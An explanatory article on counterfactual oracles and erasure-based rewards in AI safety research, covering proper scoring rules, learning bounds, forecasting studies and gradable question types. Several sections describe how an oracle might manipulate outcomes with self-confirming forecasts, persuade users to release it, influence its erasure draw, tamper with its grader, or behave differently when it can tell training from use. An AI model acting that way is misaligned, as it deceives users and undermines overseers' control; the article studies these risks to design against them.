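# What counterfactual oracles can still be used for once answers are erased

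## What is a counterfactual oracle, and why are some of its answers erased?

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that is only allowed to answer questions, so it affects the world only through people reading its answers. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads. Most of its answers go to the people who asked and produce no reward. A few, chosen at random, are hidden from everyone, and an automated system later compares them with what happened to determine the reward. The oracle is called "counterfactual" because it ends up predicting what would happen if nobody saw its prediction.

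The design comes from Stuart Armstrong's *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Armstrong revised with Xavier O'Rorke in 2018. It is part of a long effort to get useful work out of very capable AI without letting it act. An AI that can trade, send messages and run machinery can cause harm in many ways, but a well-confined oracle can cause harm only through the content of its answers. Armstrong's design is an attempt to make those answers safe. A more recent proposal in the same effort, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that estimates how probable statements are and leaves all acting to separate code that people can audit.

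### What goes wrong when accuracy earns the reward

The obvious way to get good predictions is to reward a system whenever its predictions come true, but this also rewards predictions that cause the events they predict. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. A widely respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors hear the prediction and lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. The oracle receives its full reward, just as it would have if the bankruptcy had been coming anyway.

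A prediction is self-confirming when it becomes more accurate because people heard it. It is self-defeating when their reaction makes it less accurate, as when traders act on a forecast of next week's share price and their trades push the price away from the forecast. Rewarding accuracy raises the score of self-confirming predictions and lowers the score of self-defeating ones, so training favours answers that help make themselves true. This requires no ill will in the machine, because training simply keeps whatever scored well. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (2023) raises a broader concern, that an oracle scored on accuracy gains from anything that makes the world more predictable, whether or not its prediction exactly brings itself about. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that when several different answers would each come true once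 announced, a predictor scored on outcomes can pick whichever gives it the lowest loss.

Besides self-fulfilling forecasts, Armstrong worries that a sufficiently capable oracle might write an answer that persuades its users to give it more control. Nobody knows how to model such persuasion, so Armstrong assumes the worst and replaces the problem with one from cryptography. Alice asks the questions, and Eve, an eavesdropper, sees everything Alice sees. The oracle holds a secret key and gets the maximum reward if Eve learns it. The key stands in for an argument strong enough to make Alice let the oracle out, and Eve stands in for Alice after she has heard it. Alice does not know how long the key is, so she cannot tell how long an answer is safe to read. But she can control the reward, so the problem becomes how to set it so that the oracle never gains by putting the key in its answer.

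### From question to reward

An episode is one round of question, answer and (sometimes) reward. It begins when Alice specifies a quantity whose value will be known later, such as a share's closing price one week from now. After the oracle outputs a number, a random device triggers an erasure with a small probability ε, say 1 in 100.

Usually the answer is not erased. The oracle then receives a reward of zero, whatever it answered, and its episode ends immediately. Alice reads the answer only after that, so the oracle can no longer gain any reward from her reading it, even if the answer contains the key.

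In the rare case of an erasure, the answer never leaves the box. An internal system stores it, waits out the week, looks up the closing price from a source that Alice fixed in advance, and computes a score. The oracle receives that score as its reward and the episode ends. Armstrong writes the whole arrangement in one line:

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here R is the oracle's reward, F is the quantity Alice asked about, o is the oracle's output, and E is the event that the answer is erased. The indicator I_E equals 1 if E happens and 0 if it does not, so the reward is zero whenever people read the answer. S is the scoring rule, the formula the grader uses to turn the outcome and the answer into a number.

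The choice of S determines which answer earns the oracle the best expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the forecast they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well. For a single number, Armstrong's version of the condition is that the expected score is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The negative squared error, −(F − o)², meets this condition.

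### Why the best answer is E(F | E)

Suppose the oracle is considering some answer o. (In what follows, E before a bracket means "expected value", and E after a bar means "given an erasure".) With probability 1 − ε people read the answer and the reward is zero. With probability ε the grader scores it. So the expected reward is

E(R | o) = ε · E(S(F, o) | E, o) + (1 − ε) · 0

In an erased episode nobody has seen o, so o cannot have influenced the share price or anything else that F depends on. Whatever the oracle wrote, the odds for F are the same, and the o after the bar can go:

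E(R | o) = ε · E(S(F, o) | E)

Because ε is a positive constant, it shrinks every expected reward in the same proportion and doesn't change the answers' ranking. The oracle therefore faces an ordinary forecasting problem about a quantity it cannot influence. Since S is a proper scoring rule, the oracle's best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

Squared error shows the last step at work. For any o,

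E(−(F − o)² | E) = −Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely F scatters around its mean. The first term does not contain o. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when o equals the mean.

Suppose that if nobody hears a forecast, the share will close the week at 100 with probability 0.6 and at 50 with probability 0.4, which gives a mean of 80. Suppose also that most forecasts would not change these odds even if people heard them, but that if the trusted oracle announces that the share will be worth nothing, the company collapses and the forecast comes true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) also uses this case of a company's collapse. The table compares an oracle scored on the price after people have read its forecast with a counterfactual oracle whose erasure probability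 is 1 in 100.

| Forecast | Expected score if people read it and the grader still counts it | Expected score in an erased episode | Expected reward of the counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | −10 |
| 80 | −600 | −600 | −6 |
| 75 | −625 | −625 | −6.25 |
| 50 | −1,500 | −1,500 | −15 |
| 0 | 0 | −7,000 | −70 |

The ordinary oracle does best with the forecast that ruins the company, which earns a perfect score of zero, against −600 for the honest mean. For the counterfactual oracle, the same forecast is the worst in the table, because it is scored only when no investor has heard it. The share then closes at 100 or 50, far from the forecast.

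The variance formula explains the reversal. When people read the answer o, both the mean and the variance of F may depend on it, so an oracle can raise its score by choosing an answer that makes the outcome certain and matches it. When the answer is erased, neither depends on o, so the oracle can raise its score only by bringing o closer to the mean.

A poorly chosen grader would make the oracle's answers less informative, even with erasure. Everitt and Ortega's account of the design has a simpler grader that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Under that grader, the best forecast in the example above would be 100, the most likely price, and Alice would not learn of the 40% chance of a price half as high.

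Squared error is one member of a large family of proper rules. Take any function g that is strictly convex, meaning that its curve bends upward everywhere, and let g′ be its slope. Armstrong's general score is

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

If m is E(F | E), the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) · g′(o), which is the height at m of the line tangent to the curve g at o. Because g bends upward, it lies above each of its tangent lines except at the point of contact, so the expected score is less than g(m) unless o equals m. When g(o) = o², the score is squared error again, apart from a term F² that an erased answer cannot change.

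The formula can give probabilities as well as prices. If F is 1 when the company fails and 0 when it survives, E(F | E) is the probability of failure when nobody has heard a forecast. Alice can also ask for the most likely value of some variable together with its probability. The grader scores the probability against whether the named value came up, using a g that both increases and bends upward. The best expected score for naming a value of probability p is g(p), which grows with p, so the oracle does best by naming the most likely value. Alice can also ask many questions in one episode if a single draw erases all the answers together and the grader adds up their scores.

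### What the draw and the episode have to be like

The derivation assumed that the chance of erasure is the same whatever the oracle answers. This matters a great deal with squared error, because every graded score is zero or lower, while an answer that is read earns exactly zero. An oracle that could influence the draw would therefore do best by making sure its answer was read instead of graded. Adding a constant to make the scores positive would instead give it a reason to get its answers erased. The draw must therefore use a random device that the answer cannot affect.

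The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. Honest and manipulative answers both earn zero in a read episode, so the reward there doesn't favour honesty. Read answers are honest because the oracle must choose its answer without knowing which kind of episode it is in. An oracle that could tell the two apart might forecast 80 for the grader and print anything for Alice, without losing any reward. The simplest safeguard is to draw after the oracle answers, so that there is no result to leak beforehand. Everitt and Ortega's version flips the coin after the question is submitted, which works just as well provided the result stays secret until the oracle has answered.

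What Alice does after an erasure also matters, because her behavior in the rare erased episodes determines what the oracle tells her in all the others. If she asks the same question again right away, she will probably read the second answer and act on it, and the price that the grader records for the first answer will come from a world in which she acted on a forecast. Armstrong therefore has her wait to ask again until the first question has resolved and the oracle has received its reward.

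Giving the oracle zero reward when its answer is read removes its motive to manipulate only if it has nothing to gain later. Suppose the oracle maximised its total reward over a year of questions. An answer Alice reads today would still earn nothing today, but it could steer her toward easier questions or persuade her to use a more lenient grader, which would raise the oracle's reward in later episodes where the answers are erased. The design therefore assumes that training produces an oracle that maximises its reward only within one episode, which the reward formula cannot guarantee.

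Everitt and colleagues check the arrangement with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. No arrow reaches the reward when people read the answer, and no arrow leads from the answer to the world when the grader scores it, so the oracle never has both an incentive to influence the world and a way to do it.

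### Learning from random episodes

Paul Christiano came to almost the same arrangement while working on a different problem, how a person can supervise a machine that makes decisions faster than anyone can check them. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, each time an autonomous system needs guidance, it flips a coin with a 1 in 100,000 chance of heads. On heads, a human reviews the case and gives feedback, perhaps long after the decision. Either way, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if the coin had come up heads. Since so few cases need review, one person could oversee many machines and spend hours on each case they review.

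Christiano's account also shows that "counterfactual" is a simpler idea here than it sounds. If the predictor cannot foresee the coin, then "what would the human say if consulted?" is an ordinary conditional prediction, which can be tested because a human is occasionally consulted. Similarly, E(F | E) in Armstrong's oracle requires no theory of worlds that never existed, because erasures do happen.

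In a later post, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that the scheme is close to what machine-learning engineers already do. They train a system on labelled examples and deploy it, then run into trouble when the live cases drift away from the training set. To fix this, they keep labelling a random sample of live cases and training on them. Counterfactual oversight adds that any live case may become a training case, and that this is decided only after the system has responded. If the system cannot predict the decision, it cannot detect any difference between training and use, so good behaviour in training has to carry over to use. Christiano considers this more than most purposes require, and doubts that researchers will ever need a cryptographic random number generator to pick their training cases. The scheme is useful as a model of the extreme case, where a system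 might exploit any difference it could find.

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, combines the two proposals. In Dai's restatement, "erasure" means that the current episode has become a training episode. The training is supervised, so the system learns by comparing its outputs with correct answers, or labels, and each output is graded by a simple measure of its distance from the label. People may look at the question while producing the labels, but the oracle's output must not influence the labels. Learning never stops, so the oracle can adjust as the world changes. Training episodes are selected at random, and the oracle cannot predict which ones will be chosen.

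This is the most practical description of the design, and it requires little exotic machinery. In Armstrong's paper, a small neural network learned this way with the profits of 26 invented companies. The description also shows where the guarantee is weak. Dai first held that a secure grader of this kind rules out self-confirming predictions and cheating, but later doubted this because a grader is a physical machine and a capable system might tamper with it. A commenter on the post pointed out that several groups might each run a counterfactual oracle on the same market, each with its own random draw. When one group's answer is erased, the others' answers still move prices, so each oracle could learn from the effects of the rest. Preventing this would require hiding all the oracles' answers at once, which takes coordination between their owners.

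Others have tried to get the same indifference to consequences without hiding any real answers. In Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the world model that the system plans with. Users never lose an answer, but the system presumably depends more on the model's accuracy, because there are no real erasures to reveal errors in how it represents an unread answer. Bengio and colleagues train their predictor on a fixed body of data and keep the effects of its deployed answers out of the learning process. A counterfactual oracle, by contrast, keeps learning from live outcomes, but only from those its own answer could not have affected.

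Armstrong's paper also describes a low-bandwidth oracle. People always read its answers, and its reward depends on what happens afterwards, but it must choose each answer from a short list that its users judge safe. A choice among 32 entries carries five bits of information, which should be far too little to convey a manipulative argument. Alice might supply a list of companies and reward the oracle according to how well its pick has done on the stock market by the end of the year. The pick can still affect the result, because investors may flock to whichever company the oracle names, so Armstrong recommends questions whose best answer would be the same whether or not anybody heard it.

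The low-bandwidth oracle must give short answers to be safe. A counterfactual oracle may answer at any length, but it has other limitations. It gets feedback only from the rare episodes in which its answer is erased, and a machine has to be able to grade that answer. The answer also describes what Heitzig calls "the wrong world", the one in which nobody read it.

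## How well can it learn if only erased answers are graded?

If Alice asks N questions and each answer is erased with probability ε, the grader scores about εN answers, none of which she reads. The table shows results for 10,000 questions spread evenly over a year. The count will fall within the likely range about 95% of the time.

| Erasure probability | Answers graded, and lost to Alice | Likely range | Average time between erasures |
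|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 4 to 16 | 36 days |
| 1% | 100 | 80 to 120 | 3.7 days |
| 10% | 1,000 | 940 to 1,060 | 9 hours |

Slow outcomes make this worse. Suppose every question concerns something a year away. The first grade cannot arrive until the second year, and by then Alice has had nearly 10,000 answers from an oracle that has learned nothing since it was deployed. After that, grades arrive as often as erasures happen, but each one is for an answer given a year earlier. If Alice corrects a fault, she waits another year to find out whether the correction worked, and raising ε does not shorten that wait.

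These counts are small compared with what even a toy learner uses. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), another version of Armstrong's paper, a network only has to memorise the profits of 26 invented companies, yet the plot of its progress is marked in intervals of 500 erased episodes. At ε = 1%, each interval would take 50,000 questions.

Putting many questions into one episode does not give Alice more grades per erased answer. If she sorts her 10,000 questions into 100 bundles and makes one draw per bundle at ε = 1%, she still expects 100 grades and 100 lost answers. But there is now a 37% chance that no bundle is erased and the oracle learns nothing all year. She would gain more by setting ε separately for each question, high where she can do without the answer and low where she can't. The reward formula allows this as long as the answer doesn't affect ε. However, most grades would then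 come from questions she cares little about, and they may be a poor guide to the rest.

### What a limited number of outcomes can teach

Mathematicians have studied a closely related problem called label-efficient prediction. A forecaster guesses a sequence of outcomes and can ask to see only a limited number of the true outcomes, or labels. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, found matching upper and lower bounds on the best possible forecaster's excess error under such a limit.

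Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006) sets out the method. The forecaster starts with K "experts", which are rival rules for predicting, and gives them equal weights. In each round it picks an expert at random, in proportion to the weights, and follows its advice. Then, with probability ε, it looks at the outcome, works out what each expert would have lost, divides those losses by ε, and cuts the experts' weights accordingly. Otherwise it leaves the weights unchanged. Dividing by ε compensates for the unchecked rounds, so the estimated losses are right on average. But at ε = 1%, the losses from a single unlucky round are multiplied by 100.

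The forecaster's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, and the forecaster sees about m outcomes in N rounds, the expected regret satisfies

regret ≤ N · √(2 ln K / m)

Substituting m = εN gives a bound of √(2N ln K / ε), or √(2 ln K / (εN)) per question. Seeing only a share ε of the outcomes, rather than all of them, multiplies the regret bound by 1/√ε, which is 10 at ε = 1% and about 32 at 0.1%. With ten experts and 10,000 questions, the bound per question is 0.68 at ε = 0.1%, 0.21 at 1% and 0.07 at 10%. Because no loss can exceed 1, a bound of 0.68 guarantees almost nothing.

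A cleverer algorithm would not help much in the worst case. For two experts and yes-or-no outcomes, the book proves that any forecaster limited to m labels can face a sequence on which its regret is at least 0.14 · N/√m. The proof uses a coin whose chance of heads is above or below one half by 1/(4√m). After seeing m tosses, nobody can reliably tell which way the coin is biased, however many other tosses went unseen. So m is the effective sample size, and asking more questions without erasing more answers does not make the oracle more accurate.

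Most questions are easier than the worst case. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) gives an algorithm whose regret shrinks when the experts' losses vary little from round to round. If the total variation over 10,000 rounds is about 100, then with 100 labels the regret is on the order of 100, compared with 1,000 for the standard method, ignoring constants and logarithms. A long-lived oracle could also, in principle, erase an ever smaller fraction of its answers, because Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that regret per round still goes to zero if the number of labels grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

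Castro, Hellström and van Erven's *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* saves labels differently, by letting the forecaster choose which outcomes to see. A counterfactual oracle cannot have that choice, because it would then control whether it is graded.

The theory also assumes that the outcome is the same whether or not the forecaster looks at it. Alice can look up the share price after she has read a forecast and traded on it, but that price can't be used as a label for the oracle, because the oracle's task is to predict the price when nobody has read the forecast. The bounds therefore apply to the oracle's accuracy in cases where nobody reads its forecast.

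### How many answers to give up

A rough calculation, meant only as an illustration, shows how Alice might choose the number of erasures. Let a lost answer cost her v, and let the error in each answer she uses cost k/√m, in line with the theory. Erasures are few compared with N, so her total cost is about

v · m + N · k/√m

The first term rises with m and the second falls. The sum is lowest at

m = (Nk / 2v)^(2/3)

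For N = 10,000 and k = v = 1, this gives about 290 erasures, or ε = 2.9%, and a total loss of 877. Her loss would be 3,172 with ten erasures, 1,100 with a hundred and 1,316 with a thousand, so erasing two or three times the optimal number does little harm, while erasing almost nothing does much more.

The best ε falls as the number of questions grows, reaching 0.63% at a million questions. It also falls when losing an answer does more harm, as with an urgent warning. At v = 100, Alice should accept only about 14 erasures in 10,000 questions. The formula assumes the oracle has all m grades before it gives any answer. If it learns as it goes, its average error is about twice as large and the optimum rises to roughly 460 erasures. The total loss grows as N^(2/3), the same rate Mitra and Gopalan give for the general class of problems in which each label adds to the loss.

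### Does a reward of zero mislead the learner?

In 2019, people discussing the design disagreed about how episodes in which humans read the answer affect learning. One side argued that these episodes fill the oracle's history with entries of the form "this question, this answer, reward zero", which have nothing to do with accuracy and might prevent it from ever learning. They preferred to skip the update in those episodes. The other side argued that a reward of zero already amounts to skipping the update, or at worst slows learning. Which side is right depends on the learning algorithm.

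Take a policy-gradient learner, a common kind in reinforcement learning. It gives each possible answer o a probability π(o), samples an answer, receives a reward R, and changes its parameters θ by

change in θ = α · (R − b) · ∇ log π(o)

Here ∇ log π(o) is the direction that makes o more likely, and α is the step size. The baseline b is a typical reward, subtracted to reduce noise. Without a baseline, b is zero. R is also zero in a read episode, so giving this learner zero reward has the same effect as skipping the update.

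With a baseline b, they differ. Squared-error scores are negative, so b is negative, and R − b is positive in a read episode. The learner then becomes more likely to repeat the answer it just gave, whether or not that answer is true. These updates cancel on average, because the sum of π(o) · ∇ log π(o) over all answers is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, but they still add noise.

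The amount of noise depends on the baseline. In the earlier share-price example, the honest forecast of 80 scores −400 with probability 0.6 and −900 with probability 0.4, for a mean of −600. The table covers 100 episodes, one of them with an erasure, and lists the multiplier R − b for each kind of episode. The last column measures the noise as the expected sum of the squared multipliers.

| Treatment | Mean multiplier, graded episode | Multiplier, each of 99 read episodes | Noise |
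|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | −600 | 0 | 420,000 |
| Baseline −6, the average over all episodes | −594 | +6 | 416,400 |
| Baseline −600, the average over graded episodes, used everywhere | 0 | +600 | 35,700,000 |
| Baseline −600, read episodes skipped | 0 | no update | 60,000 |

All four treatments move the oracle in the same direction on average. Using an ordinary running average as the baseline does no harm, which supports those who thought zero was fine. But skipping lets Alice use the baseline that suits graded episodes, which cuts the noise by a factor of seven. Using that baseline without skipping would produce almost 600 times the noise.

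The objection is stronger against a learner that keeps an average reward for each kind of answer and picks the highest. An answer that people have always read has an average of zero, the highest possible. A single grade of −400 or −900 pulls the average for the forecast of 80 below zero, however many zeros from read episodes are included. So the learner moves away from graded answers toward ungraded ones, and with 100 grades in 10,000 questions, many answers are still ungraded. Skipping fixes this only if an ungraded answer has no average, rather than an average of zero.

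Because scores are negative, the oracle would gain a lot from even partial influence over the draw. At ε = 1%, an answer that somehow halved its own chance of erasure could be 24 points off the honest mean and still score higher on average than the forecast of 80.

### Learning before the first erasure

An untrained oracle that learned only from erasures would first give people thousands of roughly random answers. The obvious remedy is to train it beforehand and use erasures to keep it up to date. Christiano takes this view of labels in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. He expects that a sophisticated learner that also uses unlabelled data would need about as much data as one that gets no labels.

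Erasures then serve mostly as spot checks, and ε limits what they can catch by limiting how many answers are graded. If individual scores on a probability forecast have a standard deviation of about 0.25, 100 grades estimate the average score to within 0.05, which is enough to notice that the oracle has become much worse. But 100 grades can easily miss a rare fault. If one answer in a hundred is badly wrong, there is a 37% chance that none of the graded answers will show the fault.

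The prior training must not reward manipulation either. Questions that have already been resolved are a good source of training data, because a forecast made today can't change last month's outcome. A learner graded on them has as little to gain from influencing people as it would in an erased episode, and Alice doesn't have to give up any answers.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model this way on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. Each question had a cutoff 7 to 90 days before its outcome. The model could search the web, read pages and fetch price series, all restricted to material from before the cutoff, then gave a probability p. Its reward was 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule in which lower is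 better. The model made eight attempts at each question, and training favoured the attempts that beat the group's average. In a read episode, all eight rewards would be zero and so equal to their average, which means this method skips read episodes automatically. To get 2,113 grades when only 1% of answers are erased (ε = 1%), Alice would have to ask 211,300 questions.

Training improved the model's calibration, reducing the typical gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128. On 265 later questions it had a Brier score of 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and further ahead of three other commercial models. These scores are still weak, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.25 and the market price scored 0.189. The researchers kept only questions on which the market was undecided (prices between 10% and 90%) and hid the price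 from the models.

Other studies have used more data. According to Afifi and colleagues, Turtel and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones, and it matched OpenAI's o1 in accuracy with half the calibration error. Jeen and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on about 10,000 questions, and it slightly outperformed Gemini 3 Pro. Training improved their model by 7 points when it had research material to read and 3 points when it didn't, so much of the benefit seems to come from learning to use evidence. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) addresses the shortage of market questions by generating new ones from daily news.

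The weak point of this approach is leakage. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that later information leaks into tests on past events in many ways, making the results hard to trust. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leaks through the material a model is given from outcomes already stored in its weights. Masking documents by date does not remove the stored outcomes. To avoid these, Afifi and colleagues used only questions whose cutoffs came after the base model's release. They filtered retrieved pages with a list of blocked sites, a date filter, and a second language model that judged each result. Leaks matter even more in training than in testing, because they reward the model for finding the outcome, which it cannot do in live use.

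### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Live tournaments avoid leakage because nobody knows the outcomes when forecasts are made. AI systems have caught up with the best human forecasters in these tournaments. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy. In an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, trailed the superforecasters with a Brier score of 0.101 against their 0.081. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

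Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024, and the institute concedes that its extrapolation from them grows less reliable with time. But a contest with current human forecasts produced a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points.

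Much of this accuracy may depend on human forecasts that the systems can see. Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench's market questions in *The Copier Line*. Entrants receive the current market price on these questions, and none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat it. Afifi and colleagues found that hiding the price worsened the commercial models' Brier scores by 0.055 to 0.075. An oracle would lack that help on questions that have no market. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) also lists conditional forecasts among the abilities still to be tested, and every answer from a counterfactual oracle is a forecast conditional on nobody reading it.

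Still, an oracle could already be about as good as the best humans at ordinary questions when it is first deployed, which would remove most of the need for a large ε.

### Why resolved questions do not replace erasures

Once people rely on an oracle, its answers can affect the outcomes used to train later versions. Suppose last year's version publicly predicted that a firm would fail, investors believed it, and the firm failed. A new version trained on that outcome is rewarded for making the same forecast. The new version's answer could not have affected the outcome, but its predecessor's did, so the training data brings back the preference for self-confirming forecasts. To prevent this, Alice would have to train on questions where no version's answer reached the public, and erasing answers is one way to produce them.

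Another way is to make forecasts that nobody asked for. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that generates about 2,000 new questions a day, stores a model's forecasts, and fills in the rewards as events resolve. If the operators keep those forecasts private, this is a counterfactual oracle with ε = 1, on questions whose answers nobody needs. It would yield about 750,000 grades a year, compared with 100 in Alice's case. The system still has to wait for each outcome, but it keeps making new forecasts in the meantime.

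Such a stream lacks the guarantee that Christiano wanted from random selection. Machine-made questions may differ from the ones people ask, and an oracle that can tell them apart could behave well on one kind and badly on the other. Erasing the answers to a few of Alice's own questions provides that guarantee, because any of her questions might be graded. It is probably sensible to use a large private stream for learning and a low ε on live questions to keep the oracle honest there.

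### Erasure inside the planning model

Holtman's design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* doesn't need to erase any answers. Everitt and colleagues had represented the counterfactual oracle as two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which nobody does, with the reward computed only in the second. Holtman builds the second world in software. The oracle learns a model of the world from everything it observes. It then plans in an edited copy of that model, where people see a blank screen whatever the oracle writes, and picks the answer that scores best against the outcome the copy predicts.

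Holtman points out that the model has to predict what follows a blank screen, but the real record contains no blank screens. Armstrong's erasures supply those cases, so Holtman describes them as a kind of exploration, in which a learner tries something unusual to see what happens. As a substitute for erasures, Holtman suggests using episodes in which people read the answer to some other question. If Alice asked about rainfall last Tuesday, the answer told her nothing about a share price, so that day's record shows how the price moves when she has no forecast of it.

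This works when questions are unrelated and people do not react to a missing answer. But a forecast for one bank is relevant to the price of another, and users who normally get an answer may respond to a blank screen by consulting a second oracle. The record of a system that always answers would not show that reaction. With real erasures, a prediction that is wrong because it misses the reaction lowers the reward, whereas in Holtman's oracle the same faulty model both produces the answer and scores it. Alice could check the model against actual blank screens by erasing a few answers, ten in 10,000 if she sets ε at 0.1%.

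## Which questions can be graded without anyone reading the answer?

Erasing an answer helps Alice only if a machine can score it, because nobody may read the answer after it is erased to judge whether it was good. Before she asks a question, she therefore has to decide what form the answer will take, where the grader will look up the outcome, which formula will score the answer against that outcome, and when the episode will end.

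People easily forget to specify how and when an answer will be graded, as the entries to Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) show. Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle. After seeing some entries, he added a rule that each must specify the length of the episode and how the grader would get the outcome before the episode ended. One entrant wanted to store the oracle's unread advice and reward it once humanity had become too powerful for the oracle to harm. No machine could compute that reward by a fixed date, so Armstrong referred the entrant to the rule.

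People can still help produce the outcome used for grading. Traders may set the share price, doctors may run a trial and a panel may vote, as long as none of them has seen the oracle's answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, Alice can usefully ask whether a medical treatment will work only if she actually tests it after an erasure. Her promise to do so is a commitment, something users undertake to do in erased episodes so that there is an outcome to grade the answer against. If the trial costs $10 million and ε is 1%, the commitment costs her an average of $100,000 per question, though she pays the full $10 million when an erasure occurs.

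Sometimes the outcome never reaches the grader. Write T for the event that it does, and suppose that an answer the grader cannot score earns a fixed default d. The expected reward is then

E(R | o) = ε · [P(T | E) · E(S(F, o) | E, T) + (1 − P(T | E)) · d]

In an erased episode, the answer doesn't affect T, so the default adds the same amount to every answer's reward. The best answer is E(F | E, T), the expected outcome given that nobody read the answer and the grader was still there to record what happened.

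The extra condition matters for predicting disasters, though hardly at all for share prices. One entrant noticed that an oracle trained this way would never predict a disaster severe enough to disable its own grader. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a flood that spares the grader and a 5% chance of one that destroys it. The oracle will put the risk of a flood at 0.10/0.95, or 10.5%, when the true figure is 15%. Alice could set the default to S(1, o), the score the forecast would earn if the flood came, which would make 15% the best answer. But this helps only with an oracle that works out its expected reward in advance. An oracle that learns from rewards it has received can't learn from a flood that destroys the machine it runs on.

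### Numbers, programs and texts

The table lists the main kinds of answer that a machine can score. In the row for programs, λ is a weight that Alice chooses.

| What Alice asks for | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A measured quantity F | A share's closing price | −(F − o)² |
| The probability p of an event | Whether a company fails this year | −(y − p)², where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no |
| A formal proof | A proof that a program always sorts its input correctly | 1 if the proof checker accepts it, otherwise 0 |
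| A program f | A program that estimates how long a mouse with cancer will live | −(mean squared error on held-out cases) − λ · (length of f) |
| A text | The report a committee will write next month | −d(o, t), where d is the distance between the answer and the committee's text t |

The last row covers predictions of work that people would have done. According to Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest* (2020), this kind of question produced the best entries for a counterfactual oracle.

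Vote counts are measured quantities, just as prices and temperatures are. One entrant's example was Ireland's citizens' assembly, in which 99 randomly chosen people heard from experts and members of the public before voting on questions such as abortion. No machine can grade an answer to the moral question of whether a country should legalise abortion, but it can grade a prediction of the 99 votes by adding up the squared differences between the predicted and actual counts. From the oracle's answer, Alice learns what a group of citizens would conclude after long deliberation, which is often a good part of what she wanted to know.

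Programs are a more unusual kind of answer. In the most detailed entry, researchers had treated 100 mice for various cancers five years earlier and recorded how long each one lived. The oracle must write a program that reads a plain-language description of a mouse, its cancer and its treatment, and estimates its survival. After an erasure, the grader runs the program on all 100 descriptions and scores it on accuracy and length. The entrant added the length term so that the oracle could not submit a copy of itself.

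Length alone would not stop the oracle from memorising the results. If no mouse lived longer than 1,000 days, each lifetime takes about 10 bits to record, so a table of all 100 lifetimes takes about 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. That is far shorter than any program that can interpret descriptions of cancers. The test works only if the oracle has never had access to the records, because then it can score well only by writing a program that also works for other mice.

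Other entries used the same idea. One was a request for a program that plays a game, with a reward of 1 if the program wins more than half its matches against a given opponent. Another was for the shortest program that prints a given string, which amounts to compressing the string. A third was for a program that takes one minute to estimate how well a machine-learning system will perform after a month of training. Alice has to run the full month of training to grade that program.

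Alice doesn't have to wait for the mouse outcomes, because they already exist. The grader can score every answer as soon as it arrives, as with forecasting questions that have already been resolved, and she can read the program afterwards without losing any answers to erasure. Erasure is needed only when the outcome is still in the future and people who read the answer could affect it.

### Proofs

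Formal proofs have the same advantage. A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which must follow from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. A proof checker tests every step, and the result depends on the text of the proof, not on anything people do after reading it. For a share price, E(F | E) can differ from the value Alice will see once she and others have read the forecast, but a valid proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it.

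Two entries in Armstrong's contest proposed asking the oracle for proofs, with different scoring rules. One gave −1 for a proof that the checker rejects and 0 for one it accepts. The other gave +1 for a correct proof, 0 for running out of time and minus infinity for a false proof. If a correct proof scores 1, silence scores 0 and a false proof scores −c, the oracle should submit a proof only when its confidence that the proof is correct exceeds c/(1 + c). With c = 9 that means 90%, and with an infinite penalty the oracle should stay silent unless it is certain. Alice has little reason to be so strict, because she can run the checker on every proof before she reads it, so a false one would use only some computing time.

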